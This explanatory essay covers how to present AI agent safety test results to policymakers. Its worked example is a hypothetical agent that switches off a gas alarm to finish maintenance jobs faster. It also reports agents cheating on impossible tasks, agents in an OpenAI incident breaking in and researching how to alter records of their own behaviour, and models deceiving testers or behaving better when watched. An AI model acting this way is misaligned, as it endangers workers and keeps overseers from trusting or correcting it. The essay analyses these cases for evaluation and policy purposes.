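A summary can change how a test result comes across. Suppose a developer gives an AI agent 200 simulated maintenance jobs at a chemical plant, and in three of them the agent switches off a gas alarm to finish sooner. An adviser could describe this result in at least four ways.

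| Form | Wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | The agent switched off the alarm in 1.5% of tests | Omits the number of tests |
| Success rate | The agent left the alarm on in 98.5% of tests | Omits the number of tests and makes failures easy to overlook |
| Count per million | The agent would switch off the alarm 15,000 times in a million uses | Assumes that real use resembles the tests |
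| Single case | The agent switched off a gas alarm to save time | Doesn't say how often this happened |

Only the first two are equivalent. The count per million adds a claim about the world, and the single case leaves out information the others include.

None of the four includes uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. If the true rate were 0.3%, the probability of three or more failures in 200 tests would be about 2.5%. If it were 4.3%, three or fewer would be equally unlikely. The count per million should therefore be given as "3,000 to 43,000", even if real use is exactly like the tests.

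Even if there had been no failures in 200 tests, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%.

A short brief could include all of this:

> In 200 simulated maintenance jobs, the agent switched off a gas alarm 3 times (1.5%) and left it on 197 times (98.5%). The true rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3%. The previous model switched off the alarm in 8 of 200 similar jobs (4%). The new model may be safer, but the difference could be due to chance. If gas leaked while the alarm was off, workers might not escape in time. The developer ran the tests and made some of the jobs hard to finish with the alarm on. Nobody has measured how often this happens in real plants, where the rate could be higher or lower.

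The comparison helps readers judge whether 1.5% is high, but they also need to know how uncertain it is. The new model's failure rate is 2.5 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval for the reduction from about −0.7 to 5.7, so the new model could be slightly worse. A headline such as "new model cuts failures by more than 60%" would be arithmetically correct but misleading.

The official also needs to know how often the plant would use the agent, because even an agent that succeeds 98.5% of the time can be likely to fail at least once over a few months. At a failure rate of 1.5%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent jobs is 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78%. At 0.3% it is 26%, and at 4.3% it is almost 99%.

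Even this brief isn't perfectly neutral, because it has to put either the failures or the successes first. But a reader who sees both can at least notice that they describe the same result.

### Would the rate be the same in real use?

The confidence interval covers only chance variation in the results of 200 tests. It does not account for whether the tests resemble real use, which is often the greater uncertainty.

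Testers often deliberately choose unusually difficult conditions. KQED reports that OpenAI had switched off safety filters before the test that led to the break-in, to measure what its models could do. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible. Ordinary users also set impossible tasks, but perhaps less often.

The mix of tasks alone can greatly change the failure rate. Suppose the maintenance agent switches off the alarm in 10% of jobs that it can't otherwise finish, and in 0.1% of all other jobs. If 14% of the tests are of the first kind, the failure rate is 0.14 × 10% + 0.86 × 0.1%, or about 1.5%. The same agent would fail about 0.2% of the time in a plant where only 1% of jobs are of that kind, and about 3.1% of the time in a badly maintained plant where 30% are.

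Agents may also influence each other. The interval of 0.3% to 4.3% is valid only if the tests are independent, but 700 agents that join the same attack after reading the same messages are not 700 independent failures. If the 200 maintenance tests came in groups of ten, and results within a group had a correlation of 0.5, they would be about as informative as 36 independent tests (200/(1 + 9 × 0.5)), and the interval would be more than twice as wide.

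Test records may also miss some failures. During the OpenAI incident, agents researched ways to alter records of their own behaviour. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, said that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking, its failure rate will be lower in tests than in actual use.

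Running 200 tests reveals little about very rare failures. If an agent causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses, there is only a 2% chance of seeing one in 200 tests. A regulator worried about such disasters needs other evidence too, such as an analysis of what would stop a failure from spreading.

### How well supported are these suggestions?

Some parts of the example brief have more evidence behind them than others. None of the experiments in the table below was about AI, so even the best-supported suggestions might work differently for AI risks.

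| Suggestion | Support | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Show a larger and a smaller impact side by side | Tested on officials | It made federal employees more sensitive to a programme's benefits |
| Give probabilities as numbers | Tested on officials | It made officials more cautious about a hostage rescue |
| Warn readers about overconfidence | Tested on officials | It modestly improved their probability estimates |
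| Give the number of tests as well as the interval | Tested on a mix of policymakers, aid staff and researchers | They took more account of precision when they saw the sample size |
| Include competing arguments | Tested only on the public | Framing effects were small when people met competing frames |
| Give both the failure and the success rate | Inferred | Readers can see that the two wordings are equivalent |
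| Say how the tests differ from real use | Inferred | Without this, readers may treat a test rate as a forecast |

The last two suggestions take little effort and are unlikely to do harm, so they are worth following before anyone has tested them. However, each addition makes a brief longer, and officials may not read a long one. In a post about a new research panel of public servants, the economist Mattie Toma writes that policymakers named lack of time as the main barrier to using research. An adviser who has to shorten a brief should probably keep the number of tests and drop the finer points of the statistics.

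Toma's panel, the Policymakers Lab at the University of Warwick, could help fill this gap. It invites public servants from around the world to take five-to-ten-minute surveys, which is long enough to compare the example brief with a version containing only "98.5% safe". Researchers could ask officials to estimate the number of failures in 1,000 real jobs and then approve or reject the agent. Their answers would show whether the fuller brief improves their understanding or only makes them more hesitant.

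### Should advisers tailor the message?

An adviser could also choose whichever true description is most likely to persuade each official. One senator might hear about competition with China, another about children and a third about attacks on power stations. There is a reasonable case for this, because officials are busy, their committees cover different subjects, and a warning can't protect anyone if it goes unread. A member of an energy committee, for example, has good reason to ask first about power stations.

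The measured benefit of framing is small so far. Stressing competition or ethics made little difference to how many state legislators engaged with Schiff and Schiff's emails, though it might still affect which policies they support.

Tailoring can also steer officials towards the wrong remedy. Senators spent part of the hearing on the break-in debating whether safeguards would let China get ahead. The question is legitimate, but answering it would not tell them how to prevent another break-in.

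The greatest harm from framing the same risk differently for different officials may be a loss of trust. Legislators and their staff talk to each other. If two offices discover that the same adviser told one that a system was "98.5% reliable" and the other that it "fails 15,000 times per million uses", they will have reason to doubt everything else the adviser told them. No study mentioned here has measured this loss of trust among officials receiving AI briefings, but selective disclosure has already caused anger. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal that one of its agents had got into an Australian government website, even though no personal information was exposed.

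In Briscese and List's survey, news of a failed trial reduced citizens' trust in their state treasurer's office, so an agency that publishes a bad test result should probably also explain why it runs the tests.

Which ways of framing a risk are acceptable depends partly on who is speaking. Everyone at a hearing understands that a bereaved parent, a campaigner or a company's lobbyist is there to argue for something, and officials can hear from the other side. But officials rely on civil servants and government testing institutes for a fair account. It is the official's job to decide how much risk to accept, and a civil servant who picks the wording most likely to produce a particular answer makes part of that decision for them.

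Even an open advocate has little excuse for giving only one of two equivalent wordings. Choosing to talk about children instead of power stations can be a judgement about what matters most, but giving only "98.5% safe" when "1.5% unsafe" would lead to a different decision exploits a known weakness in how people reason.

A balanced brief can give some arguments more space than others. If 20 good studies point one way and one weak study points the other, presenting them as an even dispute would also be misleading. A balanced brief can also be blunt about both severity and likelihood. An adviser can say, "This could kill thousands of people, and we think it unlikely."

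One practical compromise is to give every official the same page of evidence, with both wordings, the number of tests and the main uncertainties, plus a separate note on why the evidence matters to that official's committee. Publishing the notes together would discourage advisers from giving different offices conflicting accounts.
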